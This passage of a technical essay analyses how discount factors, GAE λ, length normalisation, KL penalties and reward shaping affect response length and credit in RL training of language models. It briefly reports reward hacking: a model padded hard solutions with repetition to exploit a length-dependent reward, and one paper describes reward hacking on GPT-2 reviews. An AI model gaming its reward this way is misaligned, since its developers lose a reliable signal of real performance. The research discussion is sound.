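To test whether minimizing the loss makes responses longer, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response received a reward of −0.5. Responses grew longer and the loss fell. They call the result direct evidence that minimizing the loss drives the growth in length.

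The argument from the loss value fails. When PPO computes an update, the sampled responses, their lengths and their advantages are fixed. The gradient therefore describes only how changing the policy's token probabilities would change the loss on those samples, and leaves out the effect of sampling longer responses next time. With a constant reward and a slow critic, the formula also gives a lower loss whenever responses get longer, whatever the reason, so the experiment can't show why they grew.

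The conclusion may still be right, for a different reason. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping at each token, and the critic predicts 0 everywhere. The average advantages of stopping and of writing on are:

| Choice | Always fails (−0.5), λ = 0.95 | Always fails (−0.5), λ = 1 | Always succeeds (+1), λ = 0.95 | Always succeeds (+1), λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | +1 |
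| Write on | −0.01 | −0.5 | +0.02 | +1 |

At λ = 0.95, the end token of a failed response gets the full penalty, while a decision to continue gets almost none, because the failure it leads to is still many tokens away. The update therefore makes stopping less likely after a failure and more likely after a success. At λ = 1, both choices get the same advantage, so this effect on length disappears.

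The pressure on length lasts only while the critic's predictions are wrong. Once it predicts −0.5 for problems the model never solves, every advantage in the first two columns is zero. Fatemi and colleagues argue that a penalty on changing the critic too quickly keeps its predictions from reaching the true value, which would preserve some of the pressure. Poor critics also contributed to the length collapse that ByteDance saw with PPO.

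At λ = 1 with the same flat critic, PPO code that averages the loss over a response favours longer failures. Each token in a failed response gets the weight −0.5/$T$, and the update follows the gradient of the expected value of −0.5/$T$, which rises with length. The loss value doesn't reveal this preference, because the average loss for a failure is 0.5 at any length.

Fatemi and colleagues recommend λ below 1 partly because their runs at λ = 1 were unstable. On the four unsolved problems, the critic's training targets began growing exponentially after about 100 steps, although every reward stayed at −0.5. With γ = λ = 1 and no other reward, the target should be exactly −0.5 for every token. Something else in the setup must have caused the growth, so this run is weak evidence against λ = 1, which worked well in Open-Reasoner-Zero.

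Their practical proposal is to train on hard problems first and then on a few that the model sometimes solves. The second phase used PPO with λ = 0.95 and only eight problems:

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Length before | Accuracy after | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 84.2 | 4,842 | 81.0 | 1,965 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 32.5 | 12,104 | 30.0 | 6,752 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 92.9 | 3,718 | 90.3 | 2,041 |
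| 7B, AIME 2024 | 53.3 | 10,510 | 51.7 | 6,632 |

Responses became much shorter, while accuracy fell by about two to three percentage points. On multiple-choice science questions, however, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 40.6% to 53.1% while length fell by two-thirds.

Something other than λ may have shortened the responses. Before this training, the 1.5B model's correct answers on MATH-500 averaged about 3,500 tokens and its wrong ones about 11,500. Much of that gap is probably due to wrong answers coming from harder problems, which take longer to work through, but some responses also get stuck in repetition or reach the length limit. Any method that reinforces success would make those responses less common. GRPO, which has no λ, also shortened responses when the researchers used it to train on small sets of problems that the model could sometimes solve.

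### Dividing by length in GRPO

Standard GRPO also averages its loss over the tokens of each response. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this averaging, as well as better reasoning, may explain why responses often grow longer during training.

For a response $y$ to prompt $x$ with advantage $A$, the update is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) = \frac{A}{T}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

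On average, this treats $A/T$ as the reward. It resembles a discount that falls as $1/T$ instead of $\gamma^T$, but it applies after GRPO has subtracted the group average. Wrong answers, which the verifier scored as 0, then have negative advantages, and delay makes them less costly. On a question with a 50% success rate:

| Response | Advantage | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 200 tokens | +1 | +0.005 |
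| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −1 | −0.005 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 |

Dividing by length makes training favour short correct answers and long wrong ones. Liu and colleagues propose a variant of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO, that removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation. In their experiments, it stopped wrong responses from growing progressively longer and maintained reasoning performance. They also found the division by length in several popular open-source implementations of PPO. They speculate that it comes from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

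The overall effect on length can be smaller than the table suggests. If responses of every length succeed equally often, the incentives for right and wrong answers cancel. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly describes the bias in GRPO as not very significant, because positive and negative samples usually balance, but finds it stronger in GSPO, a related algorithm that clips updates for whole responses. The incentives stop cancelling once a partial response shows that it has gone wrong, and from then on writing more reduces the penalty.

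Fatemi and colleagues object that Liu ignores the numerator, because a longer response adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the number that divides it. This is true of the loss value, which is $-A$ at any length if the policy hasn't changed since sampling. But the weight on the response's log-probability is still $A/T$, so the bias remains. They explain the same changes in length by arguing that a negative advantage lowers the probability of the end token and a positive one raises it. This is true even without dividing by length, but then the two effects balance on average unless stopping changes the chance of success.

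They also report a different failure on the four unsolved problems, where responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Every GRPO advantage was zero on these problems, so only the KL penalty remained, and they explain that shorter responses incur a smaller penalty. This seems incomplete, since a policy that still equals its reference model has no penalty to reduce. Something else, such as rounding errors that the optimizer magnified, would have had to move the policy first.

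Other experiments suggest that learning from failures makes responses longer. Samineni and colleagues found that fine-tuning on both right and wrong responses gave longer outputs than fine-tuning on right ones alone. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training only on positive samples with training only on negative ones. The performance trends stayed the same with Liu's correction for length bias, so that bias doesn't seem to explain the difference in accuracy between the two.

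Without the division, long responses make larger updates, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as reducing bias but making gradients noisier. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives each token the same weight. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) criticizes this too, because wrong responses contribute more to the update if they are longer than right ones. However, equal token weighting is correct for the undiscounted objective, since a response's log-probability has one term for every token.

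*Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, reports that responses kept growing under such a token-level loss, even on simple questions that the model answered correctly. It attributes this "length inertia" to the larger credit that long sequences receive. That explanation is doubtful for an algorithm that compares responses within a group, because the advantages are zero when all the answers to a question are right. Any growth on such questions must come from habits learned on harder ones.

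### Explicit length penalties

A more common way to get shorter responses is to subtract a penalty, $c$, for each token. Ayoub and colleagues describe a small penalty per step as equivalent to discounting in their setting. Near γ = 1 the two methods are similar, since both put success ahead of brevity. However, a per-token penalty applies to the length of every response, while discounting a 0-or-1 reward penalizes length only in successful ones.

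On hard problems, a per-token penalty can favor giving up where discounting still favors trying. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of earning a reward of 1 if it works for 1,000 tokens, and no chance if it stops immediately. With a penalty of 0.0002 per token, the expected return from trying is 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15, which is worse than the 0 it gets by stopping. With γ = 0.9998 instead, the expected return is about 0.04, so trying is better. Fatemi and colleagues also criticize step penalties because they can reward a model for stopping before it has solved the problem. They warn that a strong discount can shrink the reward for a distant correct answer too much for it to influence training.

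With a penalty of $c$ per token, adding a constant to every reward-model score shifts $R - cT$ equally for all responses, so the preferred length stays the same. This makes the penalty a more predictable remedy than discounting for a reward model that favors long answers, provided the penalty is small enough that the model being trained still attempts difficult requests.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared three methods of length control on mathematics, with responses of up to about 16,000 tokens:

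| Method | What it changes | Relation to discounting |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO-LP | Reduces the reward of a correct answer according to how long it is compared with other correct answers to the same question | Also leaves wrong answers at zero |
| ALP | Subtracts a cost per token, multiplied by the success rate on the question | Also costs more on easy questions, but charges wrong answers too |
| DRPO | Weights each correct answer by $\exp((1-T/C)/\lambda)$, where $C$ is the length cap | Has the same form as $\gamma^T$ |

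The weight DRPO gives a correct answer falls by the same factor with every token, exactly as a discount of $\gamma = e^{-1/(C\lambda)}$ would, where $C$ is the token cap and λ is unrelated to the λ in GAE. For a cap of 16,000 tokens and λ = 1, γ is about 0.99994. DRPO compares these weights only among correct answers, so a long correct answer still gets a positive signal, whereas it can get a negative one when RLOO or GRPO uses a discounted score.

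In many of the comparisons, accuracy rose with average length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base trained with ALP scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response. The same model trained with DAPO's averaging and no length penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. With Qwen3-1.7B, however, the run without a penalty matched or slightly exceeded the best penalized run.

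Nohara and colleagues found that with longer outputs, the model's most frequent answer was right on more problems, but individual responses differed from it more often. A length penalty may therefore help a user who takes one response, but may not help someone who samples many and takes a majority vote.

If training could find the best policy for the undiscounted reward, no length penalty could improve on that policy's accuracy. These gains, and any real ones in Ayoub's results, must therefore come from how the penalty affects training. It may reduce repetition or keep more responses within the length cap, but neither set of experiments isolates the reason.

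Other methods set a length limit or target instead of reducing the reward for each additional token. Yang and colleagues describe ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward to any response above a token limit and tightens the limit over several rounds. LEASH raises its penalty when responses exceed a target length and lowers it when they are shorter. *HMPO* (2026) multiplies the correctness reward by a factor that falls as length approaches an adaptive budget, so a correct answer over the budget earns no more than a wrong one. Discounting has no such cutoff, but a lower γ can also change how a model reasons, as *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found when it tried different discounts for different rewards.

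### Training one model on several discounts

The right discount factor depends on the user. Someone waiting for a quick reply may prefer the 500-token approach from the start of this section, while someone checking a proof may want the 1,000-token one. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes training a single model with several discount factors and pairing each with an instruction, such as "Work as quickly as possible" for a low γ and "Take as much time as needed" for a γ close to 1. Users could then choose the trade-off in the prompt.

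Repeated attempts illustrate the proposal's reasoning. Suppose each attempt takes 500 tokens and succeeds 20% of the time, and the model always recognizes a correct one. If it makes a fixed number of attempts and then answers, its accuracy is 20% with one attempt, 67% with five and 89% with ten. At γ = 0.9998, the discounted values are 0.18, 0.41 and 0.33, so five attempts are better than ten. With γ = 1, more attempts are always better, so the reward never favors stopping.

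The paper doesn't test this form of training, but others have tried instructions that state a token budget. LCPO, another method in Yang's survey, rewards a model for correct answers that keep to a target length given in the prompt. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports a small experiment of 900 training steps in which one version of the reward set only an upper limit on length. The model learned to write very short, unhelpful responses that stayed within the limit. A discount avoids this failure when the reward is 0 or 1, because a short wrong answer still gets a reward of 0. It also lets the model use more tokens on questions where they help, while a budget has to be right for each question in advance.

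Training with several discounts would probably require changing standard GRPO. On questions that the model always solves, GRPO's advantages hardly depend on γ, so the quick and the patient instructions would create almost the same pressure to be brief. RLOO preserves the size of the difference between discounted rewards. For correct answers of 200 and 1,000 tokens, its advantages would be ±0.45 at γ = 0.999 and ±0.008 at γ = 0.99999.

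## What γ does when other rewards arrive along the way

When the final reward is the only one, γ determines how much of it each token gets. Many training setups also attach rewards or penalties to individual tokens, and γ then determines how much the final reward counts relative to those. Suppose the model gets a penalty of 0.05 as soon as it writes a particular token, and a reward of 1 at the end if its answer is correct. With γ = 1, the token is worth writing if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points. With γ = 0.99 and 100 tokens still to come, it has to raise the chance by about 14 points. With 1,000 tokens to come, no improvement would be enough.

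### The KL penalty against the final reward

The most common intermediate reward in RLHF is the KL penalty. In a token's return, its own penalty counts in full, while the final reward is multiplied by $\gamma^d$, where $d$ is the token's distance from the end of the response.

Suppose one choice of token leads to a final reward of $R$, every alternative leads to 0, and nothing after that choice matters. The policy that best balances reward and penalty multiplies the reference model's odds for the good token by

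$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\gamma^d R}{\beta}\right).$$

An undiscounted run with a penalty strength of $\beta/\gamma^d$ would arrive at the same probability. At γ = 0.95, the penalty on a token 100 steps from the end is therefore in effect 169 times as strong as the penalty on the last one. If $R = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives the good token a 10% chance, the best policy gives it these chances:

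| γ | 10 tokens from the end | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.999 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 81% |
| 0.99 | 99.9% | 98% | 81% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 98% | 19% | 10.5% | 10% |

A weaker penalty doesn't help much. With β = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the chance 100 tokens from the end is still only 17%.

With a KL penalty, the fading of credit for earlier tokens changes which policy is best, even if all responses have the same length. At γ = 0.95, the best policy stays close to the reference model until the last few dozen tokens. Restoring the γ^t factor that most implementations drop from the policy gradient would not change this, because it scales a token's penalty and its share of the final reward equally.

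Discounting also shrinks the penalties on later tokens, though less than it shrinks a reward at the very end. Suppose a 500-token passage incurs a KL penalty of 0.001 per token and then earns a reward of 1. With γ = 1, the penalties total 0.5, which is less than the reward, so the policy does better to write the passage. With γ = 0.99, the penalties discounted to the first token total about 0.1 and the reward shrinks to less than 0.01, so the policy does better to avoid it.

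### Film reviews with GPT-2

Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment with this balance in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, which introduced the RL4LMs code library. They gave the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 up to 64 tokens of a film review and had it write the next 48 as positively as possible. A sentiment classifier supplied the final reward, and each token carried a KL penalty. Because the continuations were only 48 tokens long, γ could affect their length only a little.

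They measured naturalness by perplexity, which is higher when a language model (here GPT-2 itself) finds the text more surprising. The averages over several training runs were:

| Run | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| PPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.511 | 35.9 |
| PPO, γ = 0.95 | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| PPO, γ = 1 | 0.651 | 41.0 |
| PPO without the KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |

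Ramamurthy and colleagues judge that sentiment scores are about equal at γ = 0.95 and γ = 1, but that the text is substantially less natural at γ = 1. They describe γ = 1 as equivalent to a bandit problem, say that this makes training unstable, and conclude that discounting is "at least sometimes more effective for language generation". Their modification of PPO, which prevents the policy from sampling unlikely tokens, showed the same pattern. Its perplexity was 32.7 at γ = 0.95 and 43.7 at γ = 1.

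A simpler explanation is that discounting only strengthened the KL penalty, which kept the policy closer to GPT-2. Since GPT-2 is also the model used to measure perplexity, staying closer to it would almost automatically lower the score. If so, a larger β with γ = 1 would have worked just as well.

The other results fit this explanation only partly. If γ = 1 only loosened the penalty, that run should have traded naturalness for sentiment at about the same rate as the run with no penalty. A straight line between the γ = 0.95 run and the unpenalized run gives a perplexity of about 35.5 at a sentiment of 0.651, well below the 41.0 measured for γ = 1. The γ = 0.5 run is also hard to explain, because an extremely strong effective penalty should have left the model almost unchanged, but perplexity rose by nearly four points while sentiment hardly moved.

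The texts also went wrong in different ways. Without the penalty, the model wrote stock praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" regardless of the review, and the share of distinct word pairs in its output fell from 0.29 to 0.20. At γ = 1 that share stayed at 0.30, so the model did not collapse into the same few phrases. The failure at γ = 1 looks more like instability than like a policy that had found an easy way to get high scores from the classifier, although the paper's appendix also describes it as reward hacking.

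Two details of the setup make the comparison hard to interpret. The paper's text gives the standard discount as 0.95, but its list of settings for this task gives 0.99. Over 48 tokens, the opening token receives 9% of the final reward at 0.95 and 62% at 0.99. PPO also used λ = 0.95, so even the run with γ = 1 wasn't a true bandit, because the reward's direct weight still faded towards the start of the response.

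The code also adjusted β during training, raising it when the policy's distance from GPT-2 exceeded a target and lowering it otherwise. If this had kept the policy exactly at the target, discounting could only have moved the departures from GPT-2 towards the end of the text, without reducing them overall. But each adjustment changed β by at most 4%, and training had only 50 rounds of data collection. With one adjustment per round, β could have grown at most about sevenfold, which may have been too slow to restrain the undiscounted policy.

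An experiment that varied β and γ separately would settle most of this. The paper reports results for different KL targets, but separately from its comparison of discounts.

γ = 1 became standard all the same. Ramamurthy and colleagues remark that most earlier work on language already used it, and nearly all current training frameworks do too. Their result concerns a small model and a very short text, and the same discount would be far more severe over a long response.

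### A separate discount for each reward

A single γ has to suit every reward. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, by Yeo and colleagues, lets γ differ between rewards. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on long solutions from a reasoning model, then trained it with PPO on mathematics problems. Llama could write up to about 14,000 tokens per response and received two kinds of reward.

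The first reward came at the end of the response and depended on correctness and length. A correct answer earned between 1 and 2, and shorter solutions earned more. A wrong answer received a penalty of up to 10, which shrank as the attempt got longer so that the model would keep working when it was unlikely to be right. Reaching the length limit brought a penalty of 10.

With enough training, the model exploited this reward by padding its solutions to hard problems with repetition. The researchers therefore added a second reward, a penalty of 0.05 for each token in any 40-token sequence that had already appeared in the response. They found that applying the penalty at the repeated tokens worked better than making one deduction at the end.

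To give each reward $m$ its own discount $\gamma_m$, they changed PPO's advantage to

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \sum_m \gamma_m^{\,l}\, r_{m,t+l} - V(s_t),$$

with λ = 1. In words, each reward fades at its own rate on its way back, and the critic predicts the total.

Suppose that a response gets stuck in a loop and 1,000 of its tokens incur the repetition penalty. Before subtracting the critic's prediction, those penalties contribute the following amounts to the advantages of earlier tokens:

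| Discount on repetition | First penalized token | Token 1,000 steps before the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −50 | −50 |
| 0.999 | −31.6 | −11.6 |
| 0.99 | −5 | −0.0002 |

With no discount, the penalty for a loop counts as much against a sound first step as against the start of the loop, and it is far larger than the reward of at most 2 for a correct answer. A discount of 0.99 confines the penalty's effect to the loop and the few hundred tokens before it. A short horizon loses little information here because the penalty, unlike a final reward, arrives close to the tokens that caused it.

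These are the scores in per cent after training with different pairs of discounts. TheoremQA consists of university-level science and mathematics questions, and MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects:

| Discount on correctness | Discount on repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro (sample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
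| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

The evidence for using a lower discount factor on the repetition penalty is modest. A factor of 0.999 scored best on three of the four tests, but beat no discount by only 0.3 to 2.3 points. A factor of 0.99 beat no discount on MATH-500 and did worse on the other three, although the researchers used 0.99 in most of their other experiments with the penalty.

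The damage from discounting correctness is much clearer. At 0.999, reinforcement learning lowered the model's scores on three of the four tests, and at 0.99 it lowered them on all four. Ayoub and colleagues discounted correctness without such losses, but their responses were about a tenth as long and their method gave every token of a response the same reduced score. Here, tokens further from the end of a response got less credit, so most of a 10,000-token solution got almost none. The discount also weakened the penalty for running into the length limit. At 0.999, a token 5,000 steps before the limit received a penalty of less than 0.1.

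A lower discount factor on correctness also changed how the model reasoned. It wrote "alternatively," more often and, according to the researchers, quickly gave up on approaches that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer. In one extract, a model trained at γ = 0.99 switches approach twice within a few lines and decides against solving an equation directly because that "seems complicated".

They hypothesize that training undervalues the intermediate steps that lead to the correct answer because only a few tokens before the answer receive a reward. They compare this short-term thinking to a failure to delay gratification. The paper doesn't test this comparison, and counting one word can't show whether the model dropped an approach too early.

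The repetition penalty may have contributed. When credit for correctness fades, the penalty makes up more of the learning signal in the middle of a solution, and switching to a new approach helps the model avoid repeating 40 tokens. The same study found that the model wrote "alternatively," less often when repetition was increasing. Training with a discounted correctness reward and no repetition penalty would help distinguish these explanations.

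### Scoring every token with γ = 0

Setting γ to 0, its lowest possible value, removes every reward but the immediate one. If the only reward came at the end of the response, this would train only the end-of-sequence token. A γ of 0 can work if each token has its own informative reward, as in on-policy distillation.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, which is usually larger. In the on-policy version, the student writes the responses and the teacher evaluates them token by token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) uses the advantage

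$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

If the student gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher would have given it 5%, the advantage is −2.3. The method is a KL penalty with the teacher as the reference model and no final reward. The developers describe it as potentially a one-line change to reinforcement learning code that already has such a penalty. They set γ to 0 for simplicity and note that higher values are "more mathematically correct" but did not improve performance.

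One example is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because the ice melts. The student treated it as arithmetic. The teacher's scores put the largest penalties on the tokens that began the misleading phrases, and almost none on the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it. GRPO with a verifier would have penalized every token equally.

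The scores can be this specific at γ = 0 because the teacher's probabilities already partly account for what comes later. Where a solution could go in two directions, a well-trained teacher tends to give higher probability to the one that works out better when the teacher itself writes the rest, so the score for that token doesn't need to include later rewards.

In the company's main experiment, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters improved from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024 in about 150 training steps. The company also cites a larger comparison by the Qwen team, in which reinforcement learning reached 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800. These results show the value of a reward at every token from a strong teacher, but they don't establish that 0 is the best discount factor for that reward.

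With γ = 0, training also doesn't have to wait for complete responses, because no token's advantage depends on what comes later. The method has spread quickly, and Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers report using it or something similar.

LMSYS (2026) describes a version in the training framework Miles that can use the teacher's signal alone or add it to a task reward. In a first experiment without a task reward, a student learned its teacher's shorter style of reasoning without losing performance. Adding a task reward brings back the exchange rate. If both signals shared a discount of 0, the task reward would reach only the last token, so the two signals have to be handled separately, much as correctness and repetition were.

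### What the immediate penalty leaves out

The note about mathematical correctness refers to a real bias. The KL divergence between student and teacher over whole responses is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. A token affects its own divergence, but it also decides which text the student continues from, and so how far the two models will differ later. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that a loss built from separate token-level terms ignores this second effect and gives at best part of the gradient. With $\rho_t$ for the student's probability of token $t$ divided by the reference model's, and a discount added, the estimate is

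$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^k \log \rho_{t+k} \right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

With γ = 1, this is the estimate Tang and Munos recommend, and it is correct on average. With γ = 0, only $\log \rho_t$ remains in the inner sum. The sum omits terms for tokens before $t$ because they cancel on average, but terms for later tokens don't cancel.

Suppose a teacher begins a proof with algebra half the time and geometry half the time. A small student can imitate the algebra exactly, but its geometry stays at a total divergence of 1 from the teacher's however long it trains. At γ = 0, the student learns to choose each method half the time, and the divergence over whole responses averages 0.5. At γ = 1, it learns to choose algebra 73% of the time. This matches the teacher less closely at the first step but lowers the overall divergence to 0.38.

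If the student's geometry usually fails, the second policy is better because it keeps the student to methods it can carry out. The teacher's foresight doesn't cover this case, since it reflects what happens when the teacher continues the proof. But avoiding geometry could make the student worse at any problems that need it. If the student could match the teacher in every situation, the bias would not change the final result, because both versions would have the same best policy, with zero divergence.

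The correct estimate is also noisier. If the log-ratios at different tokens vary independently, the variance of the first token's weight in a 10,000-token response is about 10,000 times as large at γ = 1 as at γ = 0. Tang and Munos add that good baselines for individual tokens are hard to compute here. The added noise could explain why Thinking Machines Lab saw no benefit from a higher γ, since it may have outweighed the reduction in bias.

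The balance could change for longer tasks. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about the paper *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, reports that the token-level estimate is brittle over long horizons. The student soon reaches text that the teacher would rarely have produced, so the brittleness may come from unreliable teacher scores as much as from the missing future terms. A γ between 0 and 1 would give those terms some weight while adding less noise than γ = 1.

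The same omission occurs in ordinary reinforcement learning when developers add the KL penalty to the loss instead of the reward, as they usually do with GRPO. Each token's penalty then affects only that token. In effect, the run uses γ = 1 for the final reward and γ = 0 for the KL penalty, even if its settings list a single discount of 1.

Tang and Munos also identify a second error in common code, which would remain even if every response had only one token. The usual estimate of the penalty for GRPO is

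$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1 .$$

This has the right value on average, but the wrong gradient. The first term's gradient averages zero over the policy's own samples, so the average gradient comes entirely from the second term, which developers include only to reduce noise. It equals the gradient of the KL divergence with the two models swapped.

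The swapped penalty also pulls the policy towards the reference model, but it balances that pull against the reward differently. For a final choice with the numbers from the first table, the intended penalty gives the good token a probability of over 99.9%, while the swapped one gives it about 91%, because it heavily penalizes making tokens rare when they are likely under the reference model. In small simulations, Tang and Munos confirmed that training with the swapped penalty leads to a different policy from the intended one. They report that for language models, a correct gradient matters most when the divergence is large, as in on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines Lab's token-level update doesn't contain this second error, so their remark is not direct evidence against the lab's choice of γ = 0.

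### A horizon of 100 bytes in learned tokenization

Frequent rewards can also justify a discount between these extremes. Language models normally use a tokenizer fixed before training. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (Dauncey and Wattenhofer, 2026) instead lets the model learn where to divide text into tokens. The model reads a document byte by byte (a byte is one letter in plain English text), and a small policy decides at each byte whether to place a boundary. The text is fixed, so the policy only chooses where the boundaries go.

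Each byte after a boundary decision brings a reward that measures how much better the full model predicts that byte than a simple predictor that doesn't use the boundaries. This comparison removes much of the noise caused by some text being harder to predict. The return for a boundary decision is the discounted sum of the later rewards, with γ = 0.99, and the method compares it with the average return at the same position in other documents.

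The researchers found the basic policy gradient too noisy to learn from efficiently, so they use discounting, which adds a small bias but greatly reduces variance. If a document has 4,096 bytes and each reward has independent noise of equal size, γ = 0.99 would cut the variance of the first decision's return to about one eightieth. Discounting should weaken the signal much less, because a boundary probably matters most for predicting the next few words. The effective horizon of 100 bytes covers about 20 tokens at their target of one boundary per five bytes.

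The trained model placed boundaries mostly at spaces and line breaks, although nothing in the method favours them. With 147 million parameters, it needed 1.297 bits per byte to encode new text, compared with 1.372 and 1.386 for two earlier ways of learning boundaries. A version that took its boundaries from a conventional tokenizer needed 1.299. These comparisons test the whole method, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the discount or whether 0.99 is the best value.

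## Giving tokens their own rewards instead of discounting

Discounting shifts credit towards the end of a response whether or not the important choices occur there. An alternative is to keep γ at 1 and assign reward to the tokens responsible for it. Repetition penalties and teacher scores already apply to individual tokens, but they are additional rewards that serve other purposes. Other methods try to divide the final reward among the tokens. Some of these provably leave the best policy unchanged, while others replace the objective with a new one.

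### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. Take any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, and let it be zero for a finished response. Then add this to the reward at each step:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

The return from token $t$ becomes

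$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t}\big[r_k + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big] = G_t - \Phi(s_t).$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with the same power of γ and opposite signs, so these terms cancel. The last potential is zero, which leaves only $-\Phi(s_t)$. This term depends only on the text before token $t$, so it shifts the value of every possible next token by the same amount. The tokens' ranking and exact advantages therefore stay the same.

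Two three-token answers to the question about Australia's capital start with *It's*, followed by either *Canberra* or *Sydney*. The discount factor γ is 1, and the final reward is 1 for the right city. The accurate and misleading potentials Φ are both 0.5 for the prompt and 0.6 after *It's*. The accurate potential is 0.9 after *Canberra* and 0.1 after *Sydney*, while the misleading one is 0.2 after *Canberra* and 0.8 after *Sydney*.

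| Token | Canberra, original | Canberra, accurate Φ | Canberra, misleading Φ | Sydney, original | Sydney, accurate Φ | Sydney, misleading Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| the city | 0 | +0.3 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| end token | 1 | +0.1 | +0.8 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Total | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The right answer scores 1 more than the wrong one in every version. With the accurate potential, most of that difference comes at the city's name. The misleading potential rewards the wrong city, and a penalty at the end token then cancels that reward.

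The γ in the formula has to match the γ in training. Suppose a developer rewards each token with the plain difference, $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, but discounts these rewards at 0.99. A response that looks excellent from its first token and turns out worthless 100 tokens later gets +1 at the start and −1 at the end. Its discounted return is 0.63, although its final score is 0, so training would favour text that looks good early.

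If shaping leaves the exact advantages alone, it can help only where training estimates them badly. With a critic $U$ trained on the shaped rewards, the prediction error is

$$r_t + \gamma\big[U(s_{t+1}) + \Phi(s_{t+1})\big] - \big[U(s_t) + \Phi(s_t)\big].$$

This is the error of an ordinary critic whose predictions are $U + \Phi$, so shaping amounts to adding $\Phi$ to the critic's initial predictions. As with any critic, a bad potential only adds noise at λ = 1, but at λ = 0.95 it can bias the policy updates until the critic learns to correct it.

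### RUDDER and the ideal division

The best potential would be the exact value function. With γ = 1, the shaped reward for a token is its advantage, like the +0.25 for *Canberra* in the ten-token example at the start. After any token, the later shaped rewards average zero, so each token can be trained on its own reward alone, and even γ = 0 would do no harm.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) introduced return redistribution, which spreads a delayed reward over the earlier steps. The method trains a network to predict the final return from the sequence so far, then uses each change in the prediction as the reward for that step. The paper defines two reward schemes as return-equivalent if they have the same expected return and differ only in how they spread it over time, and it shows that such schemes have the same optimal policies.

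Return equivalence allows more ways to assign rewards to tokens than potential-based shaping does, because a token's reward may depend on the whole sequence, including later text. This flexibility causes problems for language models.

### Paying out changes in a reward model's score

A reward model computes its score from its internal state at the last token. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the same output layer at every token, which gives a score for each partial response without retraining. A token's reward is the score after it minus the score before it. In one of the paper's illustrations, a language model answers whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse. The full answer scores 0.8, and its first word, "Yes", gets the largest share.

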